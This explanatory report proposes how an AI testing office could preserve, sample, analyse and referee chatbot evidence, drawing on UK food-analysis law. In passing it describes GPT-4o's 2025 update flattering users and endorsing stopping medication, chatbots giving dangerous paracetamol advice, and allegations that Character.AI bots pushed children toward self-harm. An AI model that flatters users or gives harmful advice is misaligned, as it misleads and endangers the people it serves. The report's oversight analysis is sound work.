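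Preserved weights could also help to authenticate a disputed transcript. A tester can use them to calculate how likely the model was to write each successive word. Suppose the model gives an average probability of 80% to each word in its own replies and 20% to each word in a reply that a person invented. Over 200 words, it would be about 10^120 times as likely to produce the genuine reply as the invented one. The test is much worse at detecting small edits, because deleting the word "not" might reverse a piece of medical advice while affecting the probabilities of only a few words.

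The office also needs to check that the preserved system is the one customers used, because a developer could hand over a safer model and say it was on sale in March. If the office had collected several hundred answers in March, it could compare them with new answers from the preserved system, using the test that Gao and colleagues developed for commercial endpoints. A hash made in March would show whether the file had changed since then, but not whether customers had been using that file.

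Developers could use one snapshot for all complaints about the same version. Most changes to instructions and settings are small text files, so a developer could keep a dated history of them and combine the right entries with the stored model.

### A three-part sample for one disputed chat

Officers never divide a food complaint sample, but an office can copy the paracetamol chat without using it up. The equivalent of the three-part division would therefore apply to the complaint as well as to the office's own test purchases:

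| Part | Holder | Contents | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's part | Developer | The chat, the office's test conversations, and the developer's own logs and system version | A forged chat or an unfair test |
| Part for analysis | Laboratory | The chat and all the answers that its testers collected | A developer judging its own product |
| Retained part | Escrow service | An encrypted copy of both sets of conversations, with a system snapshot or its hash | Later changes by either side |

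The office would first help the user export the full chat, then hash and timestamp the file. On the same day, testers would ask the question 300 times from ordinary accounts and record the sessions. The office would then send the developer its part of the sample, with notice of the testing and a demand to preserve the relevant logs and product version.

The preservation demand should normally come before the warning, because a developer can correct a chatbot within minutes of receiving notice, whereas a food business can't change a sealed jar. A quick correction is good for users, and the office should not delay a warning about serious danger just to finish its tests. In an urgent case, it could send the warning and the preservation demand together. The developer would then withdraw the faulty version from public use and keep a copy for testing.

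Giving the developer the chat behind a complaint may identify the user. If the user objects, the office could send only its own test conversations. The developer could not then check the original exchange, so the office should base any finding on the tests and treat the complaint only as the reason for running them.

Some AI samples would need the equivalent of regulation 7(4). A chatbot may have relied on a live web page that has since disappeared, or on six weeks of memories that the user does not want to share. An AI agent may have sent an email that it can't send again under the same conditions. In such cases, the office would notify the developer that it had only a single-part sample, record what was missing, and treat the result with more caution. It should not use this exception just because a developer finds it inconvenient to save an old version.

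### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Litigation against OpenAI has tested how far a court can make a developer keep and disclose users' chats. Newspapers and authors accuse the company of using their work without permission, in a combined case of 16 lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026). The plaintiffs wanted evidence of ChatGPT's responses to users, including any copied passages.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in force. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

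The plaintiffs then asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million were a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most about 0.1% of the total.

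OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. Judge Wang refused, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, but Wang considered that even chats without copied passages could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

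An AI testing office would face the same problem if a developer selected the office's evidence. A search for copied articles would miss passages that didn't match the search terms. It also wouldn't give the plaintiffs the total number of conversations, which they needed to calculate how often copying occurred.

OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the chats before producing them, and a court order restricted access. Wang cited several such safeguards when she refused to reconsider, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld her decisions. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the documents' relevance, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

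Even with names removed, a chat could identify a user who mentions a rare illness, a small village and an unusual job. But removing more detail can damage the evidence. If someone asks how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old, a tester who sees only "[age]" can't tell whether the answer is dangerous. For such complaints, strict control over who reads the chat may protect the user better than heavy editing.

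In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she postponed a decision on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions against the company. The older logs matter because the filter might block the same passages if a tester asked the current product for them. Logs can therefore preserve evidence of a fault after the faulty system is gone.

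The case shows that a court can obtain chats on a very large scale, but eight months passed between the first preservation order and Stein's January ruling. An office that investigates medical advice needs a faster and much narrower power. It should be able to order a developer to preserve, within a day or so, one account's records (with the user's agreement) and the matching product version.

### Selling Character.AI's chats

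Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, so some of its records might be evidence against it. The company proposed to sell those records with the rest of the business.

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. It also included IP addresses and risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. Some users had discussed eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters.

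The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, citing the privacy policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But the policy also allowed the company to disclose certain information in a sale of its assets, according to an extract in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy*. A user who read only the first statement would probably not have expected an auction.

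The contract that the bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed in November offered little protection. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Rijo explains that Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move without further consent and clearing the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. Duncan notes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

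Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says chats will move with the platform so existing users can keep using their accounts. The buyer will not receive accounts belonging to users under 18 or any data associated with them. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December if the judge approves it.

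Excluding children's accounts meets an important part of the states' objection, but it may not cover an adult who joined at 15 and still has the old chats, or a child who registered with a false age. The states had specifically objected to selling chats that users created as minors, whatever their age now. The company says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards, but its announcement describes no binding limits on what the buyer may do with adults' conversations.

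The exclusion raises a different problem for investigators, because someone still has to keep the children's chats that lawsuits may require, and a bankrupt company is a poor long-term custodian. An AI testing office could reduce this risk by depositing evidence with an escrow service as soon as it opened a case. The agreement would have to prevent creditors from selling the evidence and the service from using it for anything else.

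A sale does not necessarily end a company's duties to its users. *The New Distressed Asset*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, argues that an American bankruptcy sale might not override European data protection law or California's privacy law. Enforcing those duties against a newly formed buyer could still be slow, so limits in the sale order would be safer.

### What to keep and what to delete

Under UK data protection law, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it. A person can ask for their data to be erased, but there are exceptions, including for some legal obligations, official tasks and legal claims. An AI testing office could probably rely on these exceptions to keep evidence for an active case. They would not justify keeping every chat in case someone complained later.

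If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, keeping all of them for 90 days means storing nine billion. If users complain about 10,000 of those, keeping only the disputed ones would mean storing about one in 900,000. Many of these would contain information about a partner, child or colleague who never agreed to share it, so the office should let only trained staff read them and record each time someone does.

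An office could keep samples for different periods depending on the case. If it decides not to test a complaint, it might delete the text after three months and keep only the date, product and type of harm. If a test found no fault, the office could delete the chat once the period for challenging the result had passed. It would keep evidence of a serious failure until any legal case ended. The Food Safety Act gives a possible outer limit, since a prosecution must begin within three years of the offence or one year of its discovery, whichever is earlier.

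The drawback of early deletion is that a user who was drawn into a false belief may not complain until months later, when the developer has already erased the conversation. The user's own copy would then be the only record, and it would be more useful if the matching version of the product still existed. Keeping that version intrudes much less on privacy than keeping conversations, because a snapshot without users' memories or logs contains little personal data beyond what the model retained from its training. Developers could therefore delete most chats after a few weeks and keep each version of the product for several years.

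## Analysing a sample, certifying the result and settling disputes

When a council has a jar of sauce tested for peanut protein, the public analyst determines how much it contains and whether that amount breaks the law. To answer the second question, the analyst has to work out which rules apply, allow for uncertainty in the measurement, and check the information on the label.

### What the analyst adds to a measurement

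A sample can fail even when its final measurements are below the legal limit. In 2024 the Government Chemist tested melamine bowls that an importer was trying to bring into the country. The laboratory filled three bowls with hot dilute acid, which stands in for food, measured how much formaldehyde came out, and repeated the test twice. In the third round every bowl was below the legal limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram. The bowls still failed, because the rules also forbid any rise from one round to the next, and in all three bowls the amount had risen between the first and second.

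Other rules leave more room for judgement. *Preventing miscarriages of justice* (Elahi, 2024) describes a dispute over jelly mini-cups, which have choked young children. The law bans certain additives from these sweets, but defines the sweets partly by their "firm consistence" and by whether the maker intends people to eat them in a single bite. The sweets in the disputed sample varied a great deal, and some fell apart too easily to meet the definition. About 60% did meet it, and the Government Chemist concluded that the product broke the law. An AI analyst would face a similar decision whenever a chatbot sometimes gave safe answers and sometimes dangerous ones.

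English law accepts only one qualification for this work, the Mastership in Chemical Analysis, which the Royal Society of Chemistry awards. Respondents to the Food Standards Agency's 2025 review defended it, arguing that someone who can run a test can't necessarily interpret the result. The FSA knows of no other country that sets a legal qualification for interpreting food tests. The drawback is that qualified analysts are scarce. One of the exams had a pass rate of 20% before the examiners made it open-book, and Great Britain has 22 public analysts.

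Official laboratories must also be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, under European rules that the UK has kept (Walker, 2020, *Why do labs get it wrong?*). Accreditation covers particular methods, and one respondent to the FSA's review counted about 66 accredited food chemistry methods at a single public analyst laboratory.

AI testing has no arrangements as settled as these. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that AI auditors should have standard training and accreditation, and should compare systems with standards set in advance, but they describe such arrangements as only just emerging. Their proposed assessment covers more than a public analyst's would, because it also examines how an organisation designed and built its system. In an early trial, they applied it to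 a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, neither of which was a consumer chatbot, and interviewed six experts.

A laboratory that tests AI could seek accreditation one method at a time, as food laboratories do. A test of advice about combining medicines would be much easier to start with than a test of whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, because pharmacists can usually agree on the right answer. A single named analyst, helped by a pharmacist or a psychologist, could still sign the certificate.

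### Choosing the standard for an AI answer

For most chatbot answers, an AI analyst would have no equivalent of the 15-milligram limit. The office could judge answers against the law, the developer's published rules for its model, or a regulator's standard.

The law has the most authority, but general laws are hard to apply to a single answer. For example, UK consumer law requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, but an analyst would struggle to say how many wrong answers about medicines a satisfactory chatbot may give.

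Developers' rules are usually more specific. They also resemble the claims on a food label, because the company has told customers what to expect and an analyst can check whether the product matches. But a company could improve its results by weakening its rules, and one that promised nothing could never fail. A regulator's standard avoids this problem and allows fair comparisons between products, although someone has to write it for each subject and keep it up to date.

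The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a developer's rules tell its chatbot to recommend a pharmacist whenever someone asks about combining medicines, while a regulator's standard requires the chatbot to point out any active ingredient that both products contain. The user asks about taking the cold remedy with paracetamol tablets, and the chatbot might give either of these replies:

| Standard | "That should be fine, but ask a pharmacist if you're unsure." | "No. Both contain paracetamol, so you could take too much." |
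|---|---|---|
| General consumer law | Unclear | Probably passes |
| Developer's rule | Passes | Fails |
| Regulator's standard | Fails | Passes |

Only the first reply follows the developer's rule, so an office that used that rule alone would certify the dangerous reply instead of the safe one.

The office should report separately whether an answer was safe by the regulator's standard and whether the product did what the company said it would, judged by the developer's rule. It should choose both standards before testing, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the result they want. It also has to decide how often a product may fail, because a chatbot that answers millions of questions will sometimes get one wrong.

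### Repeating a complaint 200 times

Suppose the laboratory asks the user's paracetamol question 200 times, each in a new conversation, and gets the dangerous advice three times. The estimated failure rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. The answer that led to the complaint doesn't count towards the total. The office chose this question because of that answer, so counting it would make the rate look too high.

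Three failures are enough to confirm that the fault exists, but not to estimate precisely how often it occurs. If people ask this question 40,000 times a year, a 1.5% failure rate means 600 dangerous answers, with an interval of about 120 to 1,700.

Uncertainty matters even more if the standard sets a limit. If the regulator tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%, the estimate of 1.5% is too high, but the analyst can't certify that the product has broken the limit because the interval includes rates below 1%. Food analysts reason in the same way. In another dispute from 2024, the Government Chemist found 0.021 milligrams per kilogram of the pesticide acephate in frozen okra, against a limit of 0.01. Even the lowest plausible value, 0.013, was over the limit, so the okra failed. The AI laboratory would need more runs to be as sure. If the rate stayed at 1.5%, 2,000 runs would give 30 failures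 and an interval from just over 1.0% to 2.1%, which would be barely enough. For the gravest harms, the standard might tolerate no failures, so a single confirmed failure would breach it.

As with routine samples, 200 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. A chatbot that gave the dangerous advice once in 1,000 runs would produce 200 safe answers in a row 82% of the time.

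Such a result should barely change anyone's view of the complaint. Suppose someone initially thinks the complaint is equally likely to be true or invented, and that if it is true, the chatbot gives the bad advice once in 1,000 times. After 200 safe answers, they should lower the probability that the complaint is true only from 50% to 45%. The certificate should state that the fault did not appear in 200 runs of a particular version, and not describe the complaint as unfounded.

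### When the grader makes mistakes

Two pharmacists could read 200 answers in a day or two. Routine sampling might produce 10,000 answers, and an office would probably use an AI grader to judge most of them. Even a good grader can give a very misleading failure rate if failures are rare.

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 answers break the standard, and the grader flags 90% of true failures and 1% of acceptable answers. It will flag nine of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable answers, so only nine of its roughly 109 flags, or about 8%, will be correct. An office that published the share of flagged answers as the failure rate would report 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%.

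If the office knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

Here that gives (0.0109 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.001, which is the true failure rate of 0.1%. The formula works well when failures are common, but when they are rare its result depends heavily on the estimated false flag rate. If the office estimated that the grader wrongly flagged 0.9% of acceptable answers when the real figure was 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it estimated 1.1%, the result would be negative.

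Food laboratories measure their errors in a similar way. They test "blank" material, which should contain none of the substance, and "spiked" material, to which they have added a known amount. In the okra case, the laboratory recovered 91% of the acephate. An AI laboratory could mix answers that experts had already judged into the grader's work. If the grader caught 90 of 100 known failures, the 95% interval for its catch rate would be about 82% to 95%, which is good enough for many purposes. The false flag rate is much harder to measure precisely. To estimate a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, experts would have to judge about 38,000 acceptable answers, nearly four times as many as the office set out to test.

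People can review just the flagged answers. At three minutes each, reading 109 takes about five and a half hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. The reviewers would confirm nine failures. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 10 failures, or 0.1% of the answers, with an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.19%. The formula alone would give an interval from zero to about 0.3%, even if the office knew both error rates exactly, because the number of false flags varies by chance.

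Reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who wrongly upheld 5% of the 100 false flags would count five acceptable answers as failures, in addition to the nine real ones. A second reviewer who hadn't seen the first one's verdicts would catch most of these errors, although both might misjudge the same difficult answers.

Reviewing the flags also doesn't find the failures that the grader missed, and there can be many of these. The filter in Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study discarded just over a tenth of the worrying conversations, and the program that sorted doctors' comments about AI scribes in 2025 at first dismissed almost a third of them as noise. Neither program was grading answers against a written standard, but both cases support checking a random sample of the answers that a grader has passed, as well as using known failures.

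An AI grader may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot it is judging. If both learned from the same outdated web page that two medicines are safe together, the grader will pass the dangerous answer every time. The risk is probably greatest when both models come from the same developer, so an outside laboratory should at least use a grader from a different company and have a pharmacist write the correct answers beforehand.

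### What the certificate should say

The form for a food certificate identifies the sample, records when the analyst received it and from whom, and gives the results. The analyst may add an opinion, and must certify that the sample did not change in a way that would affect the findings.

In 2023 the Food Standards Agency (FSA) suggested that councils should be able to request additional information about the results, because the certificate did not always contain everything they needed. Some council officers agreed that the form could be restrictive. Many other respondents objected that extra detail would create more work for analysts, including in court, and did not belong in a document whose purpose is to prove a result. One laboratory company warned that the defence might use the detail to "muddle water". In its 2025 review, the FSA left the form unchanged and proposed guidance on supplying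 the information separately.

That seems right for food, where an accredited method and a legal limit usually stand behind the number. A bare statement that a chatbot failed 1.5% of the time would be almost meaningless without the version, the question and the number of runs. An AI certificate therefore has to be somewhat longer. One for the paracetamol complaint might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
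|---|---|
| Analyst | Name, qualification, laboratory and accredited method |
| Reason for the test | Complaint about advice on combining medicines |
| Product | App and model name, free UK account, web search on, memory empty |
| Sample | The user's exact question, 200 runs, 3 to 5 March |
| Custody | File hashes; date the developer received notice; where the retained part is |
| Standard | Regulator's medicines standard, version 2, with a 1% limit |
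| Grading | Two pharmacists judged every answer independently |
| Result | 3 failures in 200 (1.5%; 95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%) |
| Changes during the test | Control questions, asked twice a day, gave no sign of an update |
| Opinion | The fault exists. The test does not establish that the rate exceeds 1% |
| Limits | Applies to this question and version, not to the product as a whole |

If an AI grader had judged the answers, the certificate would also need to state the grader's measured error rates and how many of its flags people had reviewed. The full set of questions and answers could go in an annex available only to the developer and any referee, because publishing it would let companies train their products to pass those questions.

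### Who can demand a second analysis

A business that disagrees with a certificate can ask for the retained part of the sample to go to the Government Chemist. Regulation 8 of *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013* applies once someone has begun or intends to prosecute and plans to use the analyst's result as evidence. The officer may send the retained part on their own initiative, and must send it if the prosecutor, the court or the accused asks. If the accused asks, the officer can request payment towards the analysis and refuse to send the sample if the accused does not agree.

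The Government Chemist's guidance also allows a business to request a referee analysis without waiting for a prosecution, if a dispute arises after it has tested its own part of the sample. The usual fee is £250 plus VAT, typically about 5% of the cost, which implies a total cost of around £5,000. Public funds cover most of the rest if the analysis is in the public interest.

The price reflects the amount of checking. A typical plan includes three analyses on each of three days. A second scientist witnesses the important steps, statisticians examine the results, and the Government Chemist or a deputy countersigns the certificate. The work takes at least a couple of weeks.

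Few disputes reach the Government Chemist. Its strategy for 2020 to 2023 put the workload at 10 to 15 cases a year and the savings in court costs at £1.5 million to £2.25 million, or about £150,000 a case. In 2023 there was only one case, over mould toxins in dried figs. The Government Chemist (2025) found no single explanation for the low number, but suggested that councils were taking fewer samples, port officials were busy with new border rules, and businesses had become less aware of the service. Elahi adds that some businesses lose their part of the sample or never test it.

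The number of cases rose to six in 2024. The Government Chemist found that three products broke the rules, including the okra and the bowls. In a fourth case, it reported detecting no pesticide in rice. The official laboratory withdrew its finding in a fifth, about passion fruit, after discovering a mistake in its calculations. The sixth, about the additives and choking risk in bubble tea jelly, was still open when that year's review came out. Two of the five completed cases therefore went in the business's favour.

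According to the trade news site FoodNavigator's *Majority of technical appeal results upheld* (2015), the Government Chemist upheld the official result in 85% of the appeals referred to it in 2014. But Elahi lists nine disputes over genetically modified rice products, and in four of them the referee found no modified material where the public analyst had reported some. These figures show that a second analysis often matters when someone has a reason to ask for one. They don't measure how often public analysts are wrong in general, because they cover only contested results.

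A referee may also find that neither laboratory did anything wrong. Walker describes a case where the public analyst's DNA test on a packet labelled as arrow squid pointed to a different kind. When the referee's team compared the DNA with two public databases, both kinds were likely matches. Walker concluded that the public analyst and the company's laboratory were each justified in what they reported.

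### The cumin that did not contain almond

In early 2015, several tests wrongly indicated that ground cumin from the spice company Bart Ingredients contained almond, which can kill someone with a severe allergy. The company recalled the cumin at the end of January. The Food Standards Agency had good reason to trust the result, because accredited laboratories had obtained it with two validated methods: ELISA, in which antibodies bind to an allergen's proteins, and PCR, which copies and detects its DNA.

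Nobody could explain how almond had got into the cumin. The Government Chemist's *Pioneering DNA allergen work highlighted by FSA Chief Scientist* reports that suspicion fell on mahaleb, a spice made from the stones of a type of cherry, because it had been ground on the same equipment as the cumin. Cherries and almonds belong to the same genus, *Prunus*, and have very similar proteins. FoodNavigator's *Bart Ingredients* (2015) reports that by March the company was arguing that mahaleb could trigger both tests. The company asked for a referee analysis.

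The Government Chemist's *Cumin analysis* describes the referee's investigation. Three ELISA kits confirmed that the sample contained *Prunus* protein, but could not show which plant it came from. The scientists developed a new DNA test for mahaleb, and the sample tested positive. They also used mass spectrometry, which identifies protein fragments by their mass, and found no fragments that occur only in almonds. They concluded that the material was consistent with mahaleb rather than almond, but could not rule out almond completely.

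The FSA withdrew the recall in June, five months after it began. FoodNavigator's *Cumin recall withdrawn after testing shows mahaleb not almond presence* (2015) quotes the FSA's head of consumer protection, who said the agency had been right to ask for precautionary action. That is a reasonable defence, given the danger to people with allergies and the evidence available in January. The recall was still hard on Bart Ingredients, which bore the cost even though the allergen was probably never there. The FSA did not think compensation was appropriate, according to The Grocer, and the company had not asked for any.

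The new methods could also confirm an original finding. That November, the Government Chemist's *Paprika referee sample* reported that a disputed batch of paprika contained DNA and protein consistent with almond but no mahaleb DNA.

The first cumin tests agreed because they shared a weakness, and repeating them would have produced the same mistake and made analysts more confident in it. Walker recommends using more than one kind of method for allergens when the stakes are high. Similarly, three AI graders trained on similar text might all make the same error about a medicine, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. A pharmacist who checks the ingredients on the packet would provide a much more independent test.

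### A referee for AI, and what to do when the model has changed

AI has no equivalent of the Government Chemist. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, probably has the most relevant skills. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has more experience of the careful comparison that referee work requires. A university group could also act as referee. Whoever took the role must not have carried out the first test. They would also need other work, because a caseload of one to 15 disputes a year would not keep a specialist team busy. The Government Chemist's staff also do research and give advice, and answered 49 enquiries in 2024.

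The AI referee's hardest problem would be that the developer may have replaced the product before the dispute begins. A "second analysis" could therefore mean three things, each answering a different question.

The referee could regrade the stored answers, however much the product has changed, to test whether the first analyst applied the standard correctly. If a new panel of pharmacists decided that two of the three failed answers were acceptable, the failure rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%. But regrading can't reveal whether the first laboratory used the wrong settings or an unrepresentative account.

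If the developer or an escrow service has preserved the old system, the referee can run it again, but needs many more runs than the first laboratory. Suppose the referee asks the paracetamol question 200 times and sees no failures. The developer could not use this to disprove the original three, because if both laboratories tested a system with the same failure rate, all three failures would fall in the first laboratory's half about 12% of the time. Combining the results gives three failures in 400, or 0.75%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 2.2%. A set of 2,000 runs with no failures would seriously challenge the certificate. Even if the true rate were only 0.3%, the bottom of the first laboratory's interval, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 400.

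Finally, the referee could test the current product. A good result would suggest that the developer had fixed the fault, which matters to users and may affect what action the office takes. But it would not show that the March version was safe, just as a peanut-free jar from a new batch would not show that the old batch contained no peanut.

The referee's certificate should state which of these analyses it reports. If the developer ignored a demand to preserve the old system, the original result should stand unless the referee finds a mistake in the stored answers or in how the first laboratory collected them. Otherwise a developer could win a dispute just by updating its system before the referee began work.

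## What each kind of testing finds that developers miss

Certificates and referees are worth paying for only if the tests behind them find faults that companies would otherwise miss. AI has no public analyst whose record could show whether they do, but the history of food law provides something like an experiment. For twelve years Britain relied mainly on purchasers to have food tested, and then it let officials take samples themselves.

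### Waiting for purchasers to complain

The 1860 Act allowed local authorities to appoint analysts but didn't oblige them to, and it gave officials no power to take samples. Testing usually began when a purchaser became suspicious, took the food to an analyst and paid a fee. The Act therefore relied on the public to detect adulteration, even though, according to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster* for 1860, Parliament acted because the adulterations "could not be detected by the public who suffered from them".

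*Sophistication detected* (Atkins, 1991), a history of the milk trade, found that authorities across the UK and Ireland appointed only seven public analysts in the next twelve years, and that few of them were active. In an 1870 speech recorded in Hansard, Lord Eustace Cecil, an MP who wanted a stricter law, said that there had been no convictions in London under the Act in three years and, as far as he could discover, none since it passed. Many of the victims were in no position to complain, because milk was worst in small slum shops, where customers often owed the shopkeeper money.

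Dublin was the exception. Its analyst, C. A. Cameron, was also the city's medical officer of health, and over a decade his department took more than five times as many milk samples as the rest of the UK put together. He secured many convictions under the same weak Act. This suggests that other places mainly lacked somebody to go out and collect samples, though Cameron himself may also have made a difference.

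The 1872 Act provided for official sampling, raised the penalties and put more pressure on authorities to appoint analysts. Two months after it passed, the board in Clerkenwell, London, took up the matter. It decided to hire an analyst at £100 a year and made one of its sanitary inspectors responsible for the new work, as the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell* describes. Hansard for May 1873 mentions the first report of another London analyst, who found only four of 15 samples of ground coffee genuine. In 1874 a parliamentary committee concluded that milk had greatly improved wherever authorities enforced the Act. From 1875, authorities had to appoint an analyst or share a neighbouring authority's.

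The 1872 Act changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to sampling. The committee also found that the Act had done some injustice to milk sellers. Some analysts had set their standard for milk so high that genuine milk could fail, and courts sometimes convicted retailers for what their suppliers had done. An AI office that used a bad standard would also reach wrong verdicts, and wider sampling would produce more of them.

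Official sampling could also miss adulteration. Atkins cites evidence that shopkeepers adulterated food more for regular customers than for strangers, and inspectors were usually strangers. A chatbot may behave worse with a lonely user it has talked to every night for two months than with a new account opened by an audit office, and the office would learn of this only if the user complained.

### Horsemeat that no diner could taste

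In November 2012 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) bought 27 beef burgers, 31 beef ready meals and 19 salamis and tested them for the DNA of other animals. Ten of the burgers contained horse, and none of their labels listed it (FSAI, 2013). One burger was 29% horsemeat, another 0.3%, and the other eight less than 0.1%, according to a government answer to the Irish parliament (Dáil Éireann, *Food Safety Authority Investigations*, 2013). Pig DNA was much more common, appearing in 23 of the burgers and 21 of the ready meals (The Irish Times, *Horse DNA found in third of burger products surveyed*).

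Diners could not realistically have exposed the horse meat by complaining. Alan Reilly, the FSAI's chief executive, told Carolan (2013) in *Straight from the horse's mouth* that his staff had imagined themselves as dishonest food processors. They picked products such as burgers, pies and lasagnes, in which other flavours would hide the meat. Even someone who noticed an odd taste in a cheap burger would have had little reason to suspect horse. Nobody fell ill, and tests for bute, a horse painkiller that is dangerous to people, were negative.

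The seller's checks had not caught it either. Tesco, which sold the 29% burger, had inspected the factory three times in 2012, according to The Irish Times' *Irish gave British one day's notice of horse DNA in beef*. The National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013) found that food businesses did substantial private testing. Businesses had no specific legal duty to share the results unless the tests identified a safety problem, so the authorities didn't know what companies had tested for or found.

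UK officials had last looked for horsemeat in 2003, when they found no significant problem. They knew that sellers were substituting other meats. In 2012, one in six of the 833 samples tested for type of meat contained a species that should not have been there, though none of these failures involved horse. *Review of Food Standards Agency response to the incident of contamination* (Troop, 2013) found that people in the UK were thinking about pork, chicken and cheaper beef, and nobody had considered horse.

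The FSAI had received no tip-off. The National Audit Office says that the Irish were suspicious because beef had become much more expensive without a matching rise in shop prices, while horsemeat had become cheaper. Reilly put horsemeat at €700 to €900 a tonne and beef at €3,500 to €4,000. The sampling was targeted, and the FSAI chose the target by working out how a company could profit by cheating. If it had relied only on past complaints and failures, it would have had the laboratory test for pork again.

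The FSAI was also lucky to find horse meat in a survey of only 27 burgers. Reilly told British MPs that finding the 29% burger was "like winning the Lotto", according to the Irish Examiner's *Horsemeat tests ‘were not part of conspiracy’*. Later figures support him. By the end of August 2013, UK businesses had tested 24,480 samples of beef products and found horse DNA in 47, or about 1 in 520. At that rate, the chance of finding any in 27 burgers would have been about 5%. The rate was probably higher before the scandal, when nobody was checking, so the FSAI's chances were better than this but still not good.

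The National Audit Office reports that the adulteration may have begun by April 2012, about seven months before the survey. Confirming it took nearly two more months. A timeline in The Irish Times shows that the first results arrived at the end of November. The FSAI then bought more burgers, sent portions of the original ones to a German laboratory and asked for samples of the raw ingredients. The final results came on 11 January 2013, and the FSAI published them four days later. Nine months is slow, but diners would probably never have reported the adulteration.

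An AI office could choose targets in the same way, by asking which faults would be profitable. A company might gain from using a cheaper model than the one it advertises, from conversations that go on longer than they should, or from answers that please users more than they help them.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good example of a model giving answers that please too much. The company released the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas. Dai and colleagues mention posts in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed that the earth was flat. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24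 hours.

The earlier of OpenAI's two published explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A reader could reasonably have concluded from it that nobody had foreseen the problem.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand had reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), so the company had no score to weigh against the good results. It released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

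The trial with users failed to catch the flattery because people enjoy it. This is the most instructive failure, since such a trial looks like the kind of evidence a developer should want. The update had also begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI believes helped to cause the fault. If so, users' liking for flattery helped to produce the fault and then made the trial results look good. The public complaints worked because they came from people who judged an answer absurd or dangerous, rather than rating whether they liked it.

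Complaints revealed the problem in about three days, which would be hard to beat. An office could have matched that by describing bad plans to the chatbot every day and counting how often the chatbot praised them. If the share of plans praised rose from 10% to 30%, about 60 prompts before the update and 60 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so a test that waited for an announcement would have started too late.

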